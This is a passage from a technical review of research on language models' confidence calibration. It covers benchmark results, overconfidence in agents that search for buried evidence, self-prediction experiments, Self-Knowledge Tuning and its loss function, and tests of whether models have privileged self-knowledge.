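Twelve of the 15 models beat their constant forecast, so their stated confidence helped predict which answers were right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the best Brier score. Gemini was right more often, but Claude was better calibrated and improved on its constant forecast by about twice as much. The volunteer improved on the constant forecast more than any model did. That result is only a rough guide to human ability because it comes from one person. Also, the volunteer's accuracies that the researchers report for the four kinds of question average 66%, not 70.5%.

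Within the Claude family, each release scored better than the one before. Google's models showed no such trend. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models in the test and did worst by a wide margin. Nearly all of its confidence figures were either close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort. At high effort it was 0.121, a difference within the variation between runs. Accuracy and ECE changed little between low and standard effort, so the improvement may have come mostly from better discrimination. The researchers don't report AUROC, which would show whether it did.

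GPT-5 Mini and Nano both scored better than the full GPT-5 at low effort, but the scoring rules may have helped them. The researchers scored a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which on average receives a far smaller penalty than a wrong answer with 90% confidence. Nano refused almost one question in five, often because the question asked for words from a copyrighted book.

### Clean and buried evidence

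ConfidenceBench questions fit in a single prompt, but an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task, often has to find the evidence first. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models from six companies as agents on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. One question is whether a fund may buy more of an investment it already holds. To answer, the agent has to find the fund's current value and the rule that limits how much of the investment the fund may hold.

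In the "clean" condition, the folder contained only the documents needed for the answer. In the "buried" condition, it also contained many irrelevant ones. Each model answered every question three times per condition and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its clean answers a confidence of 90 or more. Their average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. In the buried condition, 118 answers fell in that range, with an average confidence of 98.4 and an accuracy of 81.4%. The stated confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was much closer to its accuracy. Its clean answers in the same range had an average confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% were right. In the buried condition, its average confidence was 93.5 and its accuracy was 88.9%.

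These comparisons cover only the top confidence band, which makes Fable 5 look better than it was. Another 20 of its clean answers had confidence between 80 and 89, and only 65% of those were right. Sánchez publishes counts for four bands (below 60, 60–79, 80–89 and 90–100), which are enough to calculate ECE and a rough AUROC over all the answers. The AUROC figures below treat answers in the same band as tied, so they ignore any useful differences within a band.

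| Model | Clean: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Buried: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 0.156 | 0.50 | 78.9% | 0.189 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 0.046 | 0.72 | 77.9% | 0.101 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 0.030 | 0.65 | 80.5% | 0.078 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 0.069 | 0.81 | 74.0% | 0.111 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 0.147 | 0.50 | 67.5% | 0.210 | 0.66 |
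| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 0.136 | 0.58 | 74.0% | 0.205 | 0.60 |

Burying the evidence made calibration worse for all six models, because accuracy fell further than confidence did. But discrimination, as measured by a rough AUROC, improved for five of the six. Qwen3.8-Max had a higher ECE than Fable 5 when the evidence was buried, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model. None of its ten answers with confidence below 60 was right, compared with 93% of its 76 answers at 90 or above.

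Sol's stated confidence barely dropped even when its search had visibly failed. If an agent used up its search budget, the test program made it answer at once. This happened to Sol 25 times in the buried condition, and it got 11 of those answers right. Only five of its 123 answers in that condition had confidence below 90, so at least 20 of the 25 forced answers had confidence of 90 or more.

The audit probably overstates how overconfident the models were. Its automatic grader sometimes marked correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting equivalent formats changed 46 of the 1,468 grades from wrong to right. Sol would still be overconfident unless nearly all 46 answers were its own. But a broader automatic regrading, which Sánchez treats as provisional, had a larger effect. It lowered the share of all wrong answers in the buried condition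 that had a confidence of at least 80 from 72% to about 50%. The samples are also small. Each AUROC figure is based on 13 to 32 wrong answers, many of them repeated attempts at the same question.

### Predicting success before a task

A model can also state its confidence before it attempts a task, as in the study of 100 open conjectures. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this on programming in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, using Llama, GPT and Claude models. In their first experiment, they asked each model for its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately tested whether it could solve them.

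Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that failure after a positive prediction would be "a very costly mistake". Most models still did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank the tasks better, but Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its prediction.

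The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. A model received nine job offers in a row, each paying \$1 for a correct program and costing \$1 for a wrong one. It stated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result if it accepted. The model could solve only half of the tasks, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

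All the models remained overconfident, with average predictions above 50% even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only slightly, but by the fifth offer it accepted about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. Barkan and colleagues attribute the change to risk aversion. A risk-averse model declines some offers even when it rates success as more likely than failure, so a small drop in its predictions can make it decline many more.

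This experiment also provides evidence that the stated probabilities are related to the models' decisions. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for the probability threshold that best separated the offers it accepted from those it declined, allowing the threshold to vary with the money earned so far. These thresholds predicted nearly all of the models' decisions. However, each model wrote its probability and its decision in the same reply, so it may simply have made the decision fit the number it had just written.

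The profits are limited evidence of self-knowledge because of how the tasks were chosen. For most of the models, the researchers used only tasks that every model had solved or every model had failed. A model could therefore do well by judging how hard a task is in general, without any information about its own abilities.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After each call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the problem. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at ranking the problems by likelihood of success after finishing than after their first step.

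The Sonnet models' discrimination first rose and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence increased quickly on problems they would solve, which at first separated these from the rest. It then gradually increased on problems they would fail, which closed the gap. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others in calibration or discrimination.

### Abstention in recent system cards

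A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration as one part of honesty. Calibration there includes not guessing when confidence is low. A model can meet that standard by declining to answer, without stating its confidence as a number.

Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, compares it with Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was slightly lower, which means that a little under half of the additional answers were right. Suppose the older model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, for a net score of 40. If the newer one answers 20 more and gets nine of them right, it ends with 59 right and 21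 wrong, for a net score of 38. This result is about when the model chooses to answer, so we can't infer from it whether the model's stated confidence would be calibrated.

The card for the newest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, uses the word "calibrated" more loosely. It describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in a biology exercise because the model overestimated how original small variations on existing work were (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). This result is a judgment about the quality of the model's ideas and can't be compared with an expected calibration error (ECE).

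### Difficulty, answer format and scale

The same stated confidence can be accurate on easy questions and far too high on hard ones. Sánchez also gave five of the six models a simple quiz about reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 and got 97.1% right. It stated nearly the same confidence on the document questions but got only about 80% of them right. Fable 5 also got 97.1% of the quiz right but was underconfident, with an average stated confidence of 89.3. Judged on the quiz alone, Sol would seem better calibrated than Fable 5.

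Models lower their confidence on harder tasks, but not enough. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on two sets of command-line tasks. All of them lowered their predictions on the harder set, but their success rates fell further. Overconfidence grew from 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and from 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model.

The meaning of a low stated confidence depends on the answer format. A random guess is right 25% of the time on a question with four options, but almost never on an open question. The ConfidenceBench prompt states this 25% floor, and many models gave 25% as their confidence on the unknowable questions. Strong models' guesses on these questions were right far more than 25% of the time, so they were underconfident there even if they were overconfident elsewhere.

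Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086 on ConfidenceBench. On the audit's open questions, its ECE was 0.147 with clean evidence and 0.210 with buried evidence. The difference in format may have contributed to the higher ECE on the audit, but so may the different questions and the requirement to use tools. Wording can also affect calibration when the questions stay the same. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024), which found that prompt design substantially changes calibration.

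ConfidenceBench, the audit and the programming experiments all used a scale from 0 to 100, so comparing them can't show whether another scale would work better. But a fine scale helps little when a model's scores stay at one end of it. If the audit had used five steps of 20 points each, all 123 of Sol's clean answers would have been in the top step, and its AUROC would have been exactly 0.5.

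## How Self-Knowledge Tuning works

Language models often give confidence estimates that are too high, whether they are asked to write a number or to choose between "True" and "False". Self-Knowledge Tuning (SK-Tuning) tries to correct this by training. Zhang and colleagues collect a model's responses to questions with known answers, then fine-tune the model to label each response true or false. They keep the Self-Eval prompt, so the confidence estimate is still P(True).

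### From sampled answers to training examples

Building the training data takes four steps:

1. The model answers each question 30 times, with ten worked examples in the prompt. The program draws tokens in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so an answer that the model would give 70% of the time makes up about 70% of the samples.
2. DeBERTa-Large-MNLI, a smaller model trained to tell whether one statement follows from another, compares each answer with the reference answer. An answer counts as correct if each of the two implies the other.
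3. Each answer becomes a True/False example. The prompt contains five worked examples, the question and the proposed answer. The target reply is "A" (True) for a correct answer and "B" (False) for any other.
4. Repeated answers stay in the data. If the model gave the same answer 20 times, it appears 20 times.

Zhang and colleagues took 49,862 prompts from Wikipedia, a common source of pre-training text, and 32,500 from 17 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a benchmark of tasks thought to be beyond the language models of its time. They wanted both questions the model could answer and questions it couldn't, so that the samples would include true and false answers. With 30 answers to each of the 82,362 prompts, the training set has 2,470,860 examples. The model trains on each example once, at a very low learning rate, so each update changes its parameters only slightly.

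Kuhn and colleagues use the same kind of two-way comparison to group sampled answers. Here too, it can reject a correct answer for being more specific than the reference. Worked examples with short answers should make this less common, since models tend to copy the form of the examples.

SK-Tuning therefore requires tens of thousands of questions with known answers. The tuned model can then score answers to new questions without a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues describe their overall framework as working without external knowledge or human intervention, but this applies only after SK-Tuning.

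### What the loss rewards

For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, let $r_+$ be the correct verdict ("A" or "B") and $r_-$ the other one. The training loss is

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\log\pi(r_+\mid q,a)-\log\pi(r_-\mid q,a)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a verdict, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Writing $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the two probabilities makes the formula simpler:

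$$\sigma(\log p_+-\log p_-)=\frac{1}{1+p_-/p_+}=\frac{p_+}{p_++p_-}$$

This is the probability of the correct verdict, normalized in the same way that Xie and colleagues normalize "Yes" and "No". If $c$ is the normalized probability of "A", the loss is $-\log c$ for a correct answer and $-\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. With $c=0.9$, for example, the loss is 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Statisticians call this the logarithmic scoring rule, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score.

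The loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of "A" and "B". A model that gives "A" 0.60 and "B" 0.20 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.03 and 0.01, although the second model would almost always begin its reply with some other token. Self-Eval uses the probability of "A" without normalizing it, so the loss doesn't fully control that value. The difference between the raw and normalized probabilities should be small if the worked examples in the prompt keep nearly all the probability on the two letters.

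The logarithmic rule corrects extreme overconfidence more strongly than the Brier score would. Let $z$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "A" to that of "B", and let $y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of the logarithmic loss with respect to $z$ is $c-y$, while for the Brier score it is $2(c-y)\,c(1-c)$. If the model gives a wrong answer a confidence of $c=0.999$, the slopes are 0.999 and 0.002. The Brier slope is so small because a change in $z$ barely affects $c$ near the extremes. This difference matters for current models whose P(True) has collapsed to nearly 0 or 1. But when DeBERTa marks a correct answer as wrong, the logarithmic loss lowers the model's confidence in it just as strongly.

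The Brier score can work for training when confidence takes another form, such as a figure the model writes out. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the score as a training loss for these figures. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right.

### Where intermediate confidence comes from

Each question-answer pair has only one correct verdict, so its label is the same every time it appears in the data. The training target for a pair is therefore either 0 or 1, not an intermediate value such as 0.7, and the loss for that pair keeps falling as the model's confidence approaches that target.

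P(IK) differs because its labels are attached to the question, so its target is the model's success rate on that question. *Position* (2026) describes a similar target for stated confidence. The model estimates its chance of success before answering, and a proper scoring rule compares that estimate with the model's results over repeated attempts.

In SK-Tuning, intermediate confidence comes from the model's inability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model gives the same confidence $c$ to a group of answers because it can't distinguish among them, and a share $s$ of the group is correct. As with P(IK), the average loss is lowest when $c$ equals $s$. The group can include answers to many different questions. For example, if a fifth of a model's answers about when small towns were founded are correct, and it can't tell which ones, the loss is lowest when it gives them all a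 confidence of 0.2. If the model treats a new question about a small town the same way, its confidence can be about right there too.

Memorization would undermine this, because a model that memorized whether each training answer was correct could bring the loss close to zero with confidences near 0 and 1, without learning how often its answers to new questions are correct. A single pass through the data at a low learning rate reduces this risk. The repeated answers increase it somewhat, since the model may process the same answer up to 30 times in that pass.

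### An example with ten samples

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, saying "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. These answers give seven examples with the target "A" and three with the target "B". The table shows the loss at four possible stages of training.

| What the model does | Confidence in Canberra | Confidence in Sydney | Confidence in Melbourne | Average loss | AUROC |
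|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Gives every answer the overall success rate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Rejects Melbourne but can't separate the other two | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Separates the right answer from both wrong ones | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Lowering the confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 improves calibration but not discrimination, and it accounts for about a third of the possible reduction in loss. The rest requires the model to separate right answers from wrong ones. The 0.78 is 7/9, the share of correct answers among those the model still can't tell apart. A falling training loss can therefore come from better calibration, better discrimination, or both.

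The intermediate figures depend on the repeated answers, because keeping duplicates weights the data by how often the model gives each answer. If each different answer appeared only once, the data would contain one correct answer and two wrong ones. The best confidence for a model that couldn't tell them apart would then be 0.33, which is far too low for a model that is right 70% of the time.

Removing duplicates can also make confidence too high. If the model had answered "Sydney" seven times, "Canberra" twice and "Melbourne" once, its success rate would be 0.2, but removing duplicates would again give 0.33. So without duplicates, the model can become underconfident on questions it usually gets right and overconfident on questions where it keeps repeating the same mistake.

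In the doctoral thesis *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, Zhang (2025) tested the effect of duplicates by tuning Llama 2 7B without them. On CommonsenseQA, this model was clearly less well calibrated than the one trained with duplicates, and its confidence was generally too low when it was below 0.7. If the model repeated its correct answers more often than its wrong ones, removing duplicates would lower the share of correct answers in the training data, which would explain the underconfidence.

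### Results on five datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested the tuned evaluator on five multiple-choice benchmarks. It scored each option without seeing the others. In the table, "direct" is the accuracy of the original Llama 2 7B when it saw all the options and replied with a letter. For Self-Eval, accuracy is how often the correct option received the highest confidence. AUROC here compares the correct option with a randomly chosen wrong one.

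| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy: direct | Self-Eval, untuned | Self-Eval, tuned | AUROC: untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 812 | 25.5% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 0.513 | 0.590 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 54.3% | 65.0% | 70.4% | 0.798 | 0.847 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 55.0% | 65.4% | 67.4% | 0.717 | 0.757 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 1,273 | 30.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 0.528 | 0.604 |
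| MMLU | 14,042 | 44.8% | 43.3% | 49.9% | 0.595 | 0.671 |

SK-Tuning raised AUROC on every dataset, by 0.04 to 0.08. If ties are rare, one minus AUROC is the share of pairs in which a wrong option scores higher than the right one. Tuning reduced this share by 24% on CommonsenseQA and by 14–19% on the other datasets. On MedQA, the wrong option still scored higher in about two of every five pairs.

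Accuracy measures how well Self-Eval chooses among answers to the same question, so it is useful for judging whether Self-Eval could label preference data. Accuracy rose by 5 to 11 percentage points on four of the datasets. On OpenBookQA it rose by only two points, or ten questions out of 500, which could be chance.

SK-Tuning trains the model on its own answers to help it judge them, but these benchmarks supply the options. The gains therefore don't establish how much better the tuned model judges its own answers. They also don't show whether its confidence reflects its own knowledge or just how easy a question is in general.

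The evidence on calibration is narrower than that on discrimination, because Zhang and colleagues plotted confidence against success rate only for CommonsenseQA. Tuning brought the overconfident model's curve closer to the diagonal, where confidence equals success rate. Zhang and colleagues give no expected calibration error (ECE), so the size of the improvement is unclear. The evaluator also had its highest AUROC on CommonsenseQA, and calibration could be worse on medical questions, where it often fails to separate right options from wrong ones.

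Good calibration on these options would also not guarantee good calibration on the model's own answers, because the share of correct answers differs. A multiple-choice question has one correct option and several wrong ones, whereas a model may give the correct answer in 27 of 30 samples or in none.

The experiments used only models with 7 billion parameters. Because Kadavath and colleagues found that self-evaluation improves with model size, Zhang and colleagues expect larger models to benefit more. They leave open whether their approach helps models that have already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, as most chat models have.

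### Whether judging facts is easier than producing them

SK-Tuning is useful for improving a model's answers only if the model can recognize correct answers that it doesn't reliably produce. Zhang and colleagues argue that it can, because the tuned evaluator beat direct answering on all five datasets, by more than 16 points on CommonsenseQA and 12 on OpenBookQA. But the evaluator had a large advantage in this comparison because it had trained on about 2.5 million marked answers, while the model that answered directly had none of this training.

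Self-Eval without tuning is a fairer comparison, and its results are mixed. It beat direct answering by 7.2 points on TruthfulQA, 10.7 on CommonsenseQA and 10.4 on OpenBookQA, but scored 1.0 point lower on MedQA and 1.5 lower on MMLU. The MedQA difference is 13 questions and could easily be chance, while the MMLU difference is about 206 questions and is less likely to be chance.

The direct baseline may also understate what Llama 2 7B can do. Its developers reported 57.8% on CommonsenseQA and 58.6% on OpenBookQA, using different numbers of worked examples. Untuned Self-Eval's lead over those scores is smaller, at about seven points on each. On TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% for the same model when they ranked the options by the probability of their text instead of asking for a letter, though they used a slightly smaller set of questions. Some of Self-Eval's advantage could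 therefore come from the answer format, since a small model may assign the highest probability to the correct option's text but still output the wrong letter.

A deeper problem is that both methods let the model choose from a list that contains the correct answer, so it never has to produce the answer itself. The results show that scoring options one at a time can work better than asking for a letter, which is a weaker claim than that evaluation is easier than generation.

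Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested that claim more directly. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded sentences. After each pass through the sentences, they tested whether the models could state each fact, confirm the correct answer and reject a wrong one. The training data contained none of the test questions.

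Davidson and colleagues found that every model learned to judge a fact before it learned to produce it. At one stage of training, models judged answers well above chance but could produce almost none. Raw accuracy would make judging look easier than it is, because guessing "yes" or "no" is right half the time, while guessing an invented name is almost never right. With more training, the gap between judging and producing usually closed. One likely reason judging came first is that it only requires choosing between two replies, while producing a name requires getting a whole sequence of tokens right.

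The gap reopened when the researchers continued training the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the original facts fell sharply, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and leveled off at a higher level. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models can often pick out facts they fail to recall.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For facts with very little web coverage, the models could neither produce nor judge the answer. With more coverage they could judge it but not produce it, and with enough coverage they could do both. So self-evaluation should help most with facts that a model has partly learned. Llama 2 7B did little better than chance at both answering and judging on MedQA, possibly because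 it had learned too little of the material to do either.

These experiments still don't show that models can reliably catch their own mistakes. The researchers supplied the wrong answers, which can be easy or hard to reject. For example, "Banana" is easier to rule out as the capital of France than "London". They also told the models to reason before giving a verdict, while Self-Eval uses the probability of a single token.

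Outdated facts are a particular problem for this kind of self-evaluation. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in the training sentences with a new one, the models began to produce the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Self-Eval scores one answer at a time, so such a model could give high confidence to two contradictory answers.

### The same loss on a newer model

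Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained an evaluator with the same kind of loss on a newer model, Qwen3-14B. They used far less data, with four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, or 8,000 examples. They again took the labels from reference answers, but counted an answer as correct only if its text exactly matched an accepted answer after removing minor differences in form. The training changed only a small set of added parameters, which the researchers used for scoring. The original model still produced the answers.

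Their test compared the tuned evaluator with a stronger baseline than raw P(True). For both the original model and the tuned evaluator, Terven and colleagues took the difference $z$ between the scores for "True" and "False" and converted it to a confidence with

$$\hat p=\sigma(\alpha z+\beta)$$

They chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each, using 500 other TriviaQA questions. With a positive $\alpha$, this adjustment changes calibration but not the order of the answers. The system then showed an answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85, and otherwise replied "IDK" ("I don't know").

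Averaged over the two thresholds and three training runs, tuning raised the share of TriviaQA questions the system answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. The system therefore answered about 26% of all questions correctly instead of 16%, while wrong answers stayed between 4% and 5% of questions. Simply adjusting the original confidence scores would be unlikely to do this, because showing more answers in the same order usually raises the error rate. This suggests that tuning improved discrimination as well as the overall level of confidence.

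The benefit was smaller on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Terven and colleagues used a score that gives $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for "IDK", where $\tau$ is the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, more than 85% of the answers shown must be correct for the total to be positive. The tuned evaluator scored better than the original model's confidence, but its average was below zero, so a system that always replied "IDK" would have scored higher. The researchers kept the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from TriviaQA, so it is unclear from the negative score alone whether the evaluator ranked the new answers poorly or was too confident in them.

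## What a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy

Training can make a language model's confidence more accurate without giving the model any special knowledge of itself. Suppose a tuned model gives low confidence to its answers about when small towns were founded. Its confidence may depend on its own state, such as several dates being almost equally probable. Or the model may have learned only that such questions are hard, which another model or a person could learn too. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pre-training data, and the results suggested that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, mostly reflects how easy a question is for any model.

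### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. As with P(IK), the models made each prediction before answering. Some questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on many subjects, and others were medical exam questions or arithmetic problems generated by a program. The researchers kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of the training data and tested the models on those. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

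With a fixed list of options, researchers can read a model's answer probabilities directly instead of drawing samples. Yax and colleagues computed two figures for each question. The model's accuracy is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whether or not the favored option is correct. For $M$ options with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$,

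$$\text{Consistency}=1+\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j}{\log M}$$

This is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if a single option has all the probability. Four invented cases show how the two figures can differ:

| Correct option | Other three options | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
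| 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that could recognize its own errors would give high confidence in the first case and almost none in the second, while one that could detect only how settled its answer is would give the same confidence in both.

The researchers trained each model to predict its accuracy, not its consistency. They added a small set of parameters and a linear probe to the model. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer and converts it to a confidence between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared difference between this confidence and the original model's accuracy on each question.

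Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy on the test topics, with an average correlation of 0.04. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of using a figure the model writes. Like AUROC, correlation is a poor measure of calibration.

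On the medical questions, confidence followed consistency more closely than it followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high on questions the model nearly always got right, but also on many where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Confidence never fell below 0.25, the chance level, although accuracy on many questions was close to 0.

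We would expect this from a model that can't tell its confident errors from its confident right answers. As with Self-Knowledge Tuning, the training loss is then lowest when the model gives all these answers the same confidence, equal to their average accuracy. The model would be well calibrated over the group but far too confident in every answer it gets wrong.

On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so the trained model did identify questions that the original model reliably got wrong. But the arithmetic test was much closer to the training data. The researchers held out multiplication by one-digit numbers, but the training questions included multiplication by larger numbers and addition and subtraction with one-digit numbers.

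### How the two signals develop and transfer

To compare the two signals across models, Yax and colleagues took the correlation between confidence and accuracy and subtracted the correlation between confidence and consistency. A positive difference means that confidence follows accuracy more closely than it follows consistency. They then tested every trained model on all the datasets.

| Training questions | Test questions | Average difference |
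|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro or medical | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Pro or medical | All datasets | −0.13 |

Models trained on arithmetic gave confidence estimates that tracked their accuracy on arithmetic. On unfamiliar subjects, their estimates tracked how consistent their answers were, even though the researchers never trained them to predict consistency.

On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, confidence followed consistency early in training, on both training and test questions. After repeated passes through the data, confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test topics. The models had learned how they performed on particular questions, which didn't help them recognize errors on new ones. On arithmetic, confidence switched to following accuracy very early, and this extended to the test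 questions.

Yax and colleagues also used a separate model to measure how far each of the 38,581 test questions was in meaning from its 100 nearest training questions. The farther away a question was, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). Because 24,000 of the test questions were arithmetic, this trend may partly reflect a difference between arithmetic and the other subjects.

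The researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network, to test whether confidence followed consistency only because the original probe sat at the end, where the model is about to compute its answer probabilities. Confidence still followed consistency on MMLU-Pro and the medical questions. On arithmetic, it no longer followed accuracy appreciably better than it followed consistency, and its relation with distance almost disappeared (0.07).

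Yax and colleagues interpret consistency as first-person knowledge because it describes the model's own state. They compare the accuracy signal to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer similar questions. Another explanation may fit the arithmetic results better. After training on 108,000 arithmetic questions, the tuned network may have improved at arithmetic and learned to recognize the correct option. It could then give low confidence whenever the original model favored a different option. The loss of the accuracy signal at the middle probe is compatible with this explanation, because half the network may not be enough to work out the answer.

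### The outsider test

Output consistency describes a model's own state, but an outsider may be able to guess much of it from the question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of uncertainty with the share of other models that got each problem wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, semantic entropy had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with this share. The correlations were still 0.40 and 0.48 on problems the model itself had answered correctly. A model's answers tend to vary more on problems that other models find hard, even when it gets those problems right.

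Predicting its own correctness well doesn't show that a model has special access to its own knowledge. The outsider test compares its predictions with those of another model, which should be less accurate if the first model has such access.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about a system's internal states than an outsider could get with equal or less computation. They give the example of a person who wakes up and correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer that someone else used to take their temperature during the night. The report is about the person's own body, but it isn't introspection under this definition because anyone could have read the thermometer.

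They applied the test to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the real setting. Their judgments were no more accurate than those of other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

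Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict properties of their own responses. Before training, the models did about as well as a program that always guesses the most common answer. Afterward, they predicted their own behavior better than other models could predict it, though mainly in simple tasks. The tests didn't measure whether the models knew if their answers were right, and a model might predict its own answer perfectly without knowing that it is false.

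### Two models predict each other's correctness

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the outsider test to correctness. They collected answers to MMLU questions from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, and had another model mark the answers against the reference solutions. They then trained Qwen and Llama each to predict its own correctness and the other's, using about 10,000 marked examples. They measured confidence as the probability that the model would reply "yes" when asked whether the answer was right.

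In one version, the predictor saw only the question. In the other, it also saw the answer.

| Answers from | Predictor | Question only: accuracy | AUROC | Answer shown: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |

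Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. The researchers rely mostly on accuracy, which is a weak measure when the predictor sees only the question. Qwen answers about 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama about 78.3%, so a program that always predicted success would have matched these predictors' accuracy.

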